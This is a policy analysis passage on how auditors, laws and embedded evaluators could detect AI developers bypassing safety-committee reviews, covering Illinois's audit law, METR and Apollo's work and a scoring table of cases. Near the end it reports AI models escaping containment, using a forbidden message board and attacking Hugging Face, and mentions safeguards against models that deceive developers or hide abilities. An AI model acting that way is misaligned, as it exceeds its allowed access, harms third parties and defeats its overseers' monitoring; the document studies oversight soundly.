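In vouching, accountants start from an entry and look for the document behind it, which lets them find events that nobody approved. To find events that nobody listed, they have to start from a document and look for the entry, which is called tracing.

The best evidence that a veto was bypassed comes from records kept for reasons unrelated to the safety committee, such as customer invoices. A free trial produces no invoices, but server records show the large amount of computing needed to answer 20,000 people's questions. OpenAI says outside testers have examined early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and their files should also show when each version existed.

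The auditor can match an approval using the same checks as reconciliation, but should also ask a committee member whether the approval is genuine. If an entry claims that no review was necessary, the auditor should check with the person who supposedly decided that. The auditor should also get the original assessment directly from the reviewers, in case somebody softened it before the committee read it.

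The auditor's report shouldn't go to management first, because an executive may have arranged the bypass. Financial auditing in the United States already works this way. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's outside auditor has reported to a committee of independent directors, which also hires the auditor.

### How many events to check

Software can check in seconds whether every entry cites an approval. Confirming that an approval is real and covers what happened might take a person an hour, so auditors often do this for only a sample.

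Say there were 400 cases of outside access in a year, four of them unapproved, and the auditor picks 60 at random. The first unapproved case has a 340 in 400 chance of being left out of the sample. If it is left out, the second has a 339 in 399 chance, and so on. The chance of missing all four is

(340/400) × (339/399) × (338/398) × (337/397) ≈ 0.52,

so the auditor finds at least one about 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Larger samples do better:

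| Events checked, out of 400 | Chance of finding a single unapproved event | Chance of finding at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15% | 48% |
| 100 | 25% | 69% |
| 200 | 50% | 94% |
| 211 | 53% | 95% |
| 400 | 100% | 100% |

A clean sample is also weak evidence that every event was approved. If 18 of the 400 events were unapproved, a sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

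Random samples suit errors that are common and scattered, such as mistyped invoices. Bypasses are probably rare and more likely in some places than others. An auditor with time for 60 checks could examine the 40 riskiest events, such as trials by partners who hold the weights, and pick the other 20 at random from the remaining 360. The auditor is certain to find any unapproved event among the 40. If all four unapproved events are among the 360, the chance of finding at least one is 21%, compared with 48% if all 60 checks were random. This seems worthwhile if the auditor has any idea where to look, but the company must not be able to predict which events will count as risky.

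Checking every event would be better still. At an hour each, 400 events would take one person ten weeks, a trivial expense for a company with revenue above $500 million. Even 3,000 events a year would take only about a year and a half of one person's time. Sampling makes sense for a bank with millions of transactions, but there is much less reason for it with a few hundred or a few thousand events.

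An auditor cannot find events missing from the list by checking its entries, even all of them. Suppose server records show 410 cases of outside access and the list has only 400. An auditor who picks 60 of the 410 at random and looks for each on the list has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the ten missing cases. Comparing all 410 would find every one. But this only works if the server records are complete, and when a partner runs its own copy of the model, its use is not recorded on the developer's servers.

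### Illinois's yearly audit

A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that crosses the thresholds for a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply.

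Law firms differ on the scope of the Illinois audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, while DLA Piper (2026) says that the audit covers the section on safety frameworks. The Act's text supports DLA Piper's reading, because the Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to "the requirements of this Section". That section also contains the rules on transparency reports, summaries of internal use and false statements. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor need not check whether employees' warnings reached the directors.

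The auditor therefore checks whether the company followed its framework over the year, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to check each release. If the framework requires the committee to approve every deployment, a competent auditor would have to look at some deployments. The number is left to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which accountants developed mainly for financial statements. If the framework doesn't mention a committee, because the company made that commitment in a voluntary policy instead, the auditor has no committee approvals to check.

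The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power
- the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed
- the people involved, and how the auditor handles their conflicts of interest
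- the lead auditor's signature

The words "substantially" and "material" could allow a bypass to go unreported. In a financial audit, one wrong invoice in 400 usually doesn't matter because the error is small compared with the total. But one unreviewed launch in 400 could be the dangerous one, so an auditor should list every bypass as a material deviation, however rare bypasses are. The Act permits that reading but doesn't require it.

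Assessing internal controls may be more useful. An auditor could ask who can release a model in practice, whether the release system works without the committee's approval, and what happened the last time the committee objected. The answers can show that a veto would be easy to bypass, even if nobody has done so yet.

#### Independence and access

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

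The developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, so a strict auditor risks losing a client. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", which might matter for a firm like the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for independent evaluation. This spending doesn't give either company a stake in the other, but it gives Accenture more to lose from a bad report than an ordinary contractor would have. The Illinois attorney general would have to decide whether Accenture could be Anthropic's auditor in the state.

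The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including the unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The Act doesn't mention invoices or server records, so a company might argue that they are irrelevant to a safety framework. The auditor would then have to argue that those records are the only way to tell whether the list of releases is complete.

Developers may require the auditor to work on their premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits are reasonable for documents that describe how to build a dangerous model, but they make it harder to match several hundred entries against approvals. The auditor may have to do that work on a computer owned by the company under audit.

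#### What the public sees

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. As under SB 53, the developer may redact trade secrets and other sensitive information if it explains the redactions.

Under this part of the Act, even the attorney general has a right only to the redacted version. The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, so an investigator could presumably subpoena it. The legislature seems to have expected this, because it exempted any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests.

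Redactions could remove much of a finding about a bypass before publication. If a partner tried an unreleased model in an unannounced product, the company could call the partner's name, the product and the dates trade secrets. Readers would learn little more than that a deviation had occurred. The company writes the explanation of its redactions, and the Act gives the auditor no right to say publicly that the redactions removed the important part.

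The Act doesn't say who in the company receives the report, so it could go to the chief executive. A developer could promise in its framework that the safety committee will get the full text on the same day, and the next auditor would have to check that promise too.

The audit can also be slow, because the Act sets no deadline for finishing it. The Illinois duty to have and follow a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so a developer could hire its first auditor in December 2028 and publish the report in 2029, more than a year after a bypass in January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins, a company that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the Illinois attorney general can sue.

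### Other ways to look inside a developer

Outsiders have begun to look inside AI companies by agreement, ahead of Illinois's 2028 date. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, the company gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. OpenAI had also accepted conditions from California's attorney general in 2025. In the EU, the AI Office has inspection powers under the AI Act.

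| Who looks | Access | Who publishes the findings | Who can block what |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Agreed models and records | The assessors | OpenAI decides on further access and can ask for redactions |
| OpenAI's safety committee, under the California agreement | Its chair can attend the company's board meetings | Nobody has to | The committee can halt a release |
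| EU AI Office | Documents on demand, and models to test | Nobody has to | The Commission can order a model off the market |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Whatever is reasonably necessary | The developer | The developer can redact |

Nobody in the first two rows can stop a launch, and the two bodies that can stop one have no duty to tell the public what they found. The right to publish is more useful for exposing a bypass than the power to stop a launch, because the committee's veto has already failed once a bypass has happened.

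### METR at Anthropic

Six METR staff have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). A risk assessment team needs test results and safety arguments but may have no reason to see customer contracts or invoices, so METR's staff might have trouble tracing an unlisted trial.

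Anthropic describes a broader role for embedded evaluators, in which they can follow decisions about how models are built and deployed, talk to employees, and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. An evaluator who did all that would have a fair chance of noticing a release that the safety reviewers hadn't seen.

METR's first reports from inside Anthropic covered how much AI is speeding up the company's research and how dangerous that is, rather than bypassed vetoes, but they show how redaction works when the outsider publishes the report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose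 that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

That right is worth copying into the Illinois law. It doesn't require a company to reveal secrets, and it prevents a report that lacks its main evidence from passing as complete.

Seeing the underlying records also changed METR's conclusions. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a staff survey. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early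 warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had only Anthropic's view of where its models stood.

METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It therefore has no fee to lose, but it might worry about losing access, which companies grant voluntarily. This is a milder problem, and METR's published disagreements suggest that it hasn't silenced METR so far.

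### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot that followed looked much more restrictive. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

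Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behavior. Its staff can see a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, and documents setting out OpenAI's case that its models are safe. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

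OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce discovered that thousands of engineers were using an unreviewed model, it couldn't tell the public, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which receives all findings unredacted and also hears disputes about access. This is the pilot's best feature for protecting a veto, because no executive edits the report before it reaches the committee.

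Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the pilot's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would matter a great deal in a bypass. The dispute about GPT-4 Turbo was over what a lawyer had or hadn't said. An assessor who heard the lawyer's account under these terms would need OpenAI to confirm it, or a document that showed the same thing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, which would at least tell readers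 there was something to ask about.

A company has some reason to want this rule, since staff gossip can be wrong and an assessor may misunderstand it. It would be fairer to let assessors publish such a statement as unconfirmed, alongside the company's reply, as newspapers do.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes another of OpenAI's principles, that assessors should give the company time to fix problems before they publish. This delay is standard practice for security flaws because attackers could exploit them before they are fixed. A skipped review gives attackers nothing to exploit, so the same delay would only protect the company from embarrassment.

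None of the four assessors has the job of checking that the safety committee approved each release, and an assessor could finish every planned study without doing so. According to OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. These are serious subjects, and METR reported in October 2026 that the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents had gaps. Mowshowitz seems right to be glad of the assessments, which nobody forced OpenAI to allow, and to think that they fall short of Altman's promise.

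### OpenAI's agreement with California

In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) still controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. In return, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding that, unusually, gives a safety committee's powers the backing of a state official.

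The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. Under the agreement, it can require safety changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not sit on the company's board but would have "full observation rights" at its meetings and access to the information the board receives about AI safety.

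An observer at board meetings would help a committee whose company's directors are well informed. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 were not, and an observer would have learned no more than they did. To find a bypass, a committee needs to be able to get records directly from the staff who run releases, or to send someone to collect them.

The agreement also leaves outsiders uninformed about the committee's decisions. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. The attorney general can enforce the agreement against OpenAI, but he first has to find out that somebody has ignored the committee.

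### The EU AI Office's inspection powers

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, working through its AI Office, can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an API or other means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market.

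The power to demand documents is the one that could reveal a bypass. If a developer's report to the AI Office says that its safety committee approved a model on 3 June, an official could ask for the minutes of the committee's meeting and the version number it considered. Testing the model would show what it can do but wouldn't show who approved it.

However, officials need a reason to ask. Like a whistleblower in the EU, they would have to connect the missing approval to one of the AI Act's own duties, and they would probably start with a developer whose report looked odd. These articles also don't let officials search a company's offices, as they can in EU competition cases, so the provider chooses which documents to hand over. The threat of a fine makes it riskier to leave one out, but somebody still has to suspect that it exists.

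### The right to audit a partner

Most of these arrangements cover only the developer, so they would probably not have revealed Microsoft's test in India. The developer needs a contract that lets it, or someone it trusts, inspect the partner's records.

Audit clauses are common in software contracts. Microsoft's volume licensing agreements let it send an independent auditor to check how a customer uses its products, normally with 30 days' notice, and the customer pays for the audit if 5% or more of the use turns out to be unlicensed. A company that audits its customers this way can hardly call it unreasonable for an AI developer to check which of the developer's models it is running.

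An audit clause meant to catch bypasses would need to differ from a licensing clause in a few ways. The safety committee should be able to order the audit without asking the commercial team. If the committee includes the partner's people, as the Deployment Safety Board did, those members shouldn't vote on it. The partner should have to keep its access log for several years, because 30 days is long enough to shut down a trial and delete the evidence. The audit right should also outlast the contract, because partners have the least reason to help once it ends.

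Partners will worry about trade secrets here too. An independent accounting firm can address most of this concern by examining the records and reporting only the mismatches. The committee would learn, for example, that the partner had given 20,000 users a certain model on 15 April without an approval, but nothing about the approved trials. Cloud companies often offer customers a standard security report instead of allowing inspections. These reports describe how a company controls access to its systems, but don't usually list which models it ran for whom.

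The harder problem is again that a developer may depend too much on its partner to insist on the clause or to use it. The developer's legally required safety framework could help. If the developer promised in its framework to put an audit clause in every contract that hands over a model's weights, and to use the clause at least once a year, leaving it out would be a breach in California, and from 2028 the Illinois auditor would check for the omission. The developer could then tell its partner that the law required it to include and use the clause.

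## Which rules would have caught the documented cases

One way to compare the five tools is to ask, for each known case, whether each tool alone would have led to the four steps of detection. Someone would have had to record the event, get the record to a person not involved in the bypass, compare it with what the safety committee had approved, and report any mismatch to someone who could act on it. It also matters who would have taken these steps and how soon, because a committee that learns of a trial after the launch can do little about it.

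The comparison assumes that whoever runs the tool runs it honestly and that everyone else behaves as they did at the time, so an executive who misled a colleague still does. This assumption favors audits, because a friendly or incompetent auditor can sign clean reports for years.

A rule gets credit here if the mismatch would have reached somebody with the power to act, whether or not that person would have acted. Nobody can know what a committee would have done with a warning. By Kokotajlo's account, the Deployment Safety Board did nothing to stop Microsoft even after the board learned of the India test.

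Each cell in the table has two verdicts. The first assumes that the laws of December 2026, as written, had been in force at the time, and it includes the Illinois audits that begin in 2028. The second assumes that legislators, or companies in their contracts, had drafted the rule to expose bypasses. For example, partners would have to log their trials, and every log entry or public report would cite the committee's approval or attach a written reason for not having one. "Perhaps" means the result depends on a fact nobody has established, or on somebody deciding to speak up.

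| Case | Access log | Release registry | Required reports | Whistleblower channel | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on Bing in India | No / Yes | No / Perhaps | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| Three GPT-4 features | No / Perhaps | No / Perhaps | No / Perhaps | No / No | No / Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo claim | No / Yes | No / Perhaps | No / Perhaps | No / Yes | No / Perhaps |
| Bard assessment (alleged) | No / No | No / No | No / No | No / Yes | No / Yes |
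| Deep Think update | No / Yes | No / Yes | Perhaps / Yes | Perhaps / Perhaps | Perhaps / Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | No / No | No / No | Yes / Yes | Perhaps / Perhaps | Perhaps / Yes |
| Hugging Face incident | No / No | No / No | No / Perhaps | Perhaps / Perhaps | Perhaps / Perhaps |

Current law has a clear yes in one of 35 cells, for the public documents on GPT-5.3-Codex. Rules drafted for the purpose have 15. Audits would have caught the most cases, five of seven, but they are the slowest, since a yearly audit can arrive a year or more after the event. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 included an audit requirement that would have started only in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. That would have been too late for all seven cases.

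### GPT-4 and the legal thresholds

The first verdict for the India test is "no" in every column, mostly because GPT-4 was too small. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text published by AGORA. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used to train AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. OpenAI has never published the number, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of five to change the result.

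OpenAI was also too small to count as a large frontier developer. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which for a test in November 2022 means 2021. Press reports put OpenAI's 2022 revenue at around $30 million, about 6% of the $500 million threshold, and its 2021 revenue is unlikely to have been higher. GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, so 2022 revenue would have applied, and OpenAI would still have been far below the threshold.

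SB 53's revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Microsoft earned far more than $500 million a year, so OpenAI would have passed the revenue test if a court had decided that Microsoft controlled it. OpenAI would still have failed the computing test, because a large frontier developer must also have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

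The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so if Epoch AI's estimate is right, the AI Act would have required OpenAI to notify the European Commission of GPT-4. The Commission might then have known in 2022 that the model existed, but not that people in India were already using it.

The computing threshold still leaves a gap. Suppose OpenAI, which is now a large frontier developer, gave a partner a new model of GPT-4's size. The model would not be a frontier model, so SB 53 would require no transparency report, and OpenAI's safety framework would not have to cover it. The law's whistleblower chapter is broader because it covers danger from any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), whatever its size. A covered employee could report that the partner's trial posed a catastrophic danger, but could not rely on the missing review alone, since skipping it would not violate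 SB 53.

By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company or model is covered. The computing threshold does badly on that criterion, since nobody outside OpenAI can confirm even GPT-4's figure. Raising the threshold to keep up with the largest models would also exempt more models like GPT-4, which was probably the most capable language model in the world when Microsoft tested it on the public.

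### Finding a hidden release

A partner's log is the quickest way to catch a case like the India test. If Microsoft had been required to log the trial, and the trial began in November 2022, the Deployment Safety Board would have seen the entry in a monthly reconciliation by the end of December at the latest. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, so the board would have had weeks to object to a small trial, which is easier than objecting to a product that millions of people have heard about.

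It is less clear whether a registry would have caught the Sydney case, which depends on a complaint that almost nobody read. On 23 November 2022, a user called Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had become rude and dismissed as useless a threat to report it. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that about three months passed before Ben Schmidt, who works at an information mapping company, noticed the post. Schmidt remarked that Microsoft's service representative had "no idea what's going on".

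A rule requiring Bing to display its model's name and version might not have exposed the GPT-4 trial through Gupta's complaint. Gupta could have copied the name and version into the complaint, and anybody could have looked them up in a registry. But Microsoft said that Sydney ran on "earlier models" in India, and nobody has shown that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. An accurate label might have named an old, approved model that matched the registry, while the GPT-4 trial continued among other users who didn't complain.

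A required public report would have caught the bypass if the rule treated a partner's trial with the public as a release, which SB 53 arguably doesn't. Microsoft or OpenAI would have had to publish a document about an unreleased model before the public used it, with a line for the committee's decision. Companies would strongly object to this, and it might stop some harmless trials. A confidential report to the committee would also catch the bypass, with fewer of these drawbacks, but it would be nearly the same as the partner's log.

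A whistleblower rule would have caught the trial, since one of OpenAI's directors learned of it from a tip. With a proper channel, the tip would have been a report that somebody had to answer instead of a chance conversation. Current law would not have protected that report, because skipping the review broke no law. An audit of Microsoft's servers would also have found the trial, but perhaps only after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

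### False claims of approval and false reports of legal advice

The alleged false claims about approval of the three GPT-4 features and about legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo require different rules to catch, because an approval normally leaves a document and legal advice often doesn't.

When somebody claims an approval, a director can ask to see it. Toner did, and the claim failed because the approval didn't exist. An audit would also have caught the claim about the three features, because auditors routinely check claims against a committee's own papers. If the committee sent every decision directly to the directors, they could make the same check themselves, and faster. This would take almost no work, and it would have exposed the mistake on the day Altman made it.

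An access log would have been slower, because it records use by outsiders and Altman made the claim while the features were still under discussion. The log would have shown entries without approvals only if OpenAI shipped the two unapproved features, and only some time after the directors had relied on his statement.

A whistleblower channel would not have caught this case, although it worked in India. To report the false claim, an employee would have needed to know both what the committee had decided and what Altman had told the directors. The committee's members were not necessarily told what he had said in the boardroom, and the directors didn't know the decision. Regular copies of the committee's decisions would have let the directors check the claim.

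A missing memo is weak evidence that a report of legal advice is false, because the lawyer may have given the advice orally. Someone who took part in the conversation has to contradict the report, as Kwon did when Murati asked him, or a rule has to require the advice in writing so that a missing memo becomes stronger evidence. Even sworn testimony is weaker than a document. In the deposition Harrison Dupré describes, the lawyers asked Murati whether she believed that Altman had been telling the truth, and she inferred her "no" from what Kwon had told her.

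Under a written rule, the access log would have recorded a "yes" for GPT-4 Turbo, and whoever prepared the release would have had to attach either an approval or a signed statement that none was needed. That person would have asked the legal department for the statement, and the lawyers there would have replied that they had not said the release could skip approval. This would have happened before the launch, and nobody would have had to accuse the chief executive of anything.

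A registry or a public report with the same field might have caught this case, but the document could have named the legal department without anyone there reading it. An audit might also have caught it. But if Murati's question led OpenAI to send the model to the Deployment Safety Board after all, the auditor would have found a valid approval and no sign of the earlier claim.

A channel to the committee would have worked quickly, since Murati knew both Altman's version and Kwon's, but she might not have used it. Toner described her as hesitant, and few chief technology officers want to report their chief executive to an anonymous hotline. Still, Murati kept a record of Altman's conduct, which suggests she wanted somebody to see it.

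### A softened assessment

In the Bard case, somebody allegedly softened the reviewers' risk assessment before the launch. Logs, registries and reports would not have caught this, because they compare a release with its approval and the two would have matched. A public report could even have made things worse by repeating the milder assessment under the company's name.

Reviewers could catch an altered assessment because they know what they wrote. A whistleblower channel open to them would have caught it, and so would an audit that collected the original assessment from the reviewers or from the document system's record of earlier versions. A cheaper precaution would be to let reviewers send their text straight to the committee, so that nobody in between can edit it.

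### The cases of 2026

When Google upgraded Deep Think on 12 February 2026, SB 53 was in force and Google was above both thresholds, but the law only might have caught this case. A transparency report was due at release if the model was new or substantially modified, and Google decided for itself that the February version needed no new assessment. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later. Google DeepMind warns in the card that it may update it from time to time, and gives the publication date only as "February 2026", which can't settle a dispute in which one week matters.

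A registry would have been the fastest tool, because Google would have had to name the version on the day subscribers got it. Google's own reviewers could have used a private log with the model's fingerprint to check whether their approval came before 12 February. Outsiders still don't know whether it did, so they can't tell whether the case was a bypass or only a late publication.

The same doubt arose a year earlier, when Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was coming, but a week later there was still no card. Outsiders couldn't tell from the missing card whether the testing had happened, because a company can test on time and publish late. SB 53 now makes a late report on a covered model a violation from the first day,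 so the attorney general could at least ask why the report was late.

The GPT-5.3-Codex case is the only one in which current law clearly succeeded. The Midas Project compared two public documents and made its accusation within days of the model's release, so the first three steps of detection took about a week. The fourth step may never have happened, and California's attorney general, who can act, would not say whether there was an investigation.

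In July, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were questioning whether OpenAI had properly put in place the same kind of safeguard, meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities, for large-scale internal use. Nobody has shown that any lapse in these safeguards caused the attack. But outsiders had raised the issue in February, and if an official had asked OpenAI for evidence then, the answer would have been useful in July.

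The case also shows a drawback of relying on companies' own statements. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "high" level for hacking, but was treating it as if it had. That decision triggered the promise that critics then accused the company of breaking. A developer that had rated the same model lower would not have faced that accusation. So unless an auditor also checks the ratings, the reports are better at catching companies that describe their models frankly. Illinois's audit is rated "perhaps" because the auditor will check compliance with the framework but might accept the company's reading of an ambiguous sentence. An auditor who could interview the people who wrote the sentence would have a better chance of learning what they meant.

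The Hugging Face incident is a useful test, even though it wasn't a bypass, because the law was supposed to deal with this sort of danger. Logs and registries would not have caught it, because nobody gave an outsider access and the models reached the outsider themselves. For at least two days, the evidence was split between two companies. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED, but didn't know whose models were responsible, while OpenAI had the models but hadn't connected them to the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI employee who said the company carefully monitored agents on its coding platform but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it didn't monitor by default.

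In California's view, its reporting rule didn't apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reach a similar but more tentative conclusion. They think the condition of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. They also point out that the models may have simply used every available means to finish the task, without deceiving OpenAI.

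Their main objection is that a developer often can't judge these conditions without the facts a report is supposed to provide. They would require companies to report events that are unexpected or reveal a safety or security failure, even if nobody has been harmed. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI law, said publicly that the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the bill. Bores has an interest in defending the original bill, but the final law's definition is clearly narrow.

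A wider rule might have helped before July. A team at OpenAI noticed in late May that an agent was using a forbidden message board. If containment failures had been reportable even without an injury, California's 15-day deadline would have brought a report to the state by about mid-June, roughly a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena also want authorities to ask whether the developer had seen similar incidents before, which would have drawn attention to the earlier warnings. The rule might still have failed, because the team would have had to recognize the message board as a reportable failure, and OpenAI's leaders missed its significance.

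It is also unclear, for a similar reason, whether whistleblower rules would have caught this case. Two employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly. A channel to the directors might have made a difference, but only if the directors had overruled a release schedule. An auditor who tested the monitoring before the summer might have found the same gap, as METR's testers found others later in the year.

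### How much several tools catch together

No tool gets a yes in every row, so a company or a legislature would want more than one. Invented numbers show how much each addition is worth. Suppose an access log catches 25% of all bypasses, a whistleblower channel 30% and an audit 20%, and that the success of one tells us nothing about the success of the others. The log misses 75%. The channel misses 70% of those, and the audit misses 80% of what remains:

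0.75 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.42.

Together the three catch 58%, almost twice as many as the best of them alone.

The tools are unlikely to be independent in practice. Suppose that in half of all bypasses, the managers responsible also control the log, the hotline and the auditor's access, and all three tools catch nothing. To keep their averages of 25%, 30% and 20%, the tools would have to catch 50%, 60% and 40% of the other half. Together they would miss 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12% of that half and catch 88%, which is 44% of all bypasses. That is 14 percentage points less than if the tools were independent.

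The total could fall further, to 30%, if the whistleblower channel also finds every bypass that the log or the audit finds. If no two tools ever find the same bypass, the total is 25 + 30 + 20 = 75%. This is a good reason to choose tools that suit different evasions. A partner's log is good for revealing hidden trials, while an employee who wrote an assessment is good at noticing that somebody softened it. A second log that covers the same events as the first would add very little, however accurate it was.

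Putting the tools under different people also helps. The safety committee could keep the log, an outside firm could run the hotline, and independent directors could hire the auditor. But they may all rely on the same frightened staff for information, which limits the benefit. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the three safety researchers fired by OpenAI said in October 2026 that their dismissal would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended the decision. If the researchers are right, fear would weaken the hotline and also the work of auditors and embedded assessors, who learn a great deal from interviews with employees.

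### The bypasses nobody knows about

The table covers only cases that became public. Five of the seven involve OpenAI. OpenAI may bypass its reviews more often than its competitors do, but it is also the company whose directors dismissed its chief executive, whose former staff talked to a book author, and whose co-founder's lawsuit put its executives under oath. A company with loyal staff and no lawsuits could have done the same things without the public finding out.

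This bias also affects the verdicts on the tools. Insiders exposed the older cases, so those cases favor tools that depend on insiders. Outsiders found the 2026 cases involving Deep Think and GPT-5.3-Codex by reading public documents, so those cases favor registries and reports. The table is missing any bypass that no employee noticed and no document mentioned, which is the kind that would show how well an audit of server records works.

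A company's silence can mislead. In the week OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted that their models had escaped containment, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had had no such incidents. Meta disclosed a similar incident within days. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". Companies can also undercount, as Symantec did when its own first count of its improper test certificates found only about one in eight.

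Seven cases are also very few. Three of the tools would each have caught three of the seven if legislators had drafted them for the purpose. Even if the seven were a random sample of all bypasses, which they aren't, the 95% confidence interval for such a tool's true catch rate would run from about 10% to about 82%. The table is a reasonable guide to which evasion defeats which tool, but it is almost no help in estimating how often a tool would succeed.

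If two tools searched for bypasses separately, the overlap between their findings could be used to estimate how many both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tips reveal 8 bypasses in an industry over a year and auditors find 6, including 2 of those 8. The auditors have found a quarter of the bypasses known from tips. If they find a quarter of all bypasses, the total is about 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24. The two searches have found 12 different bypasses, so about 12 remain unknown.

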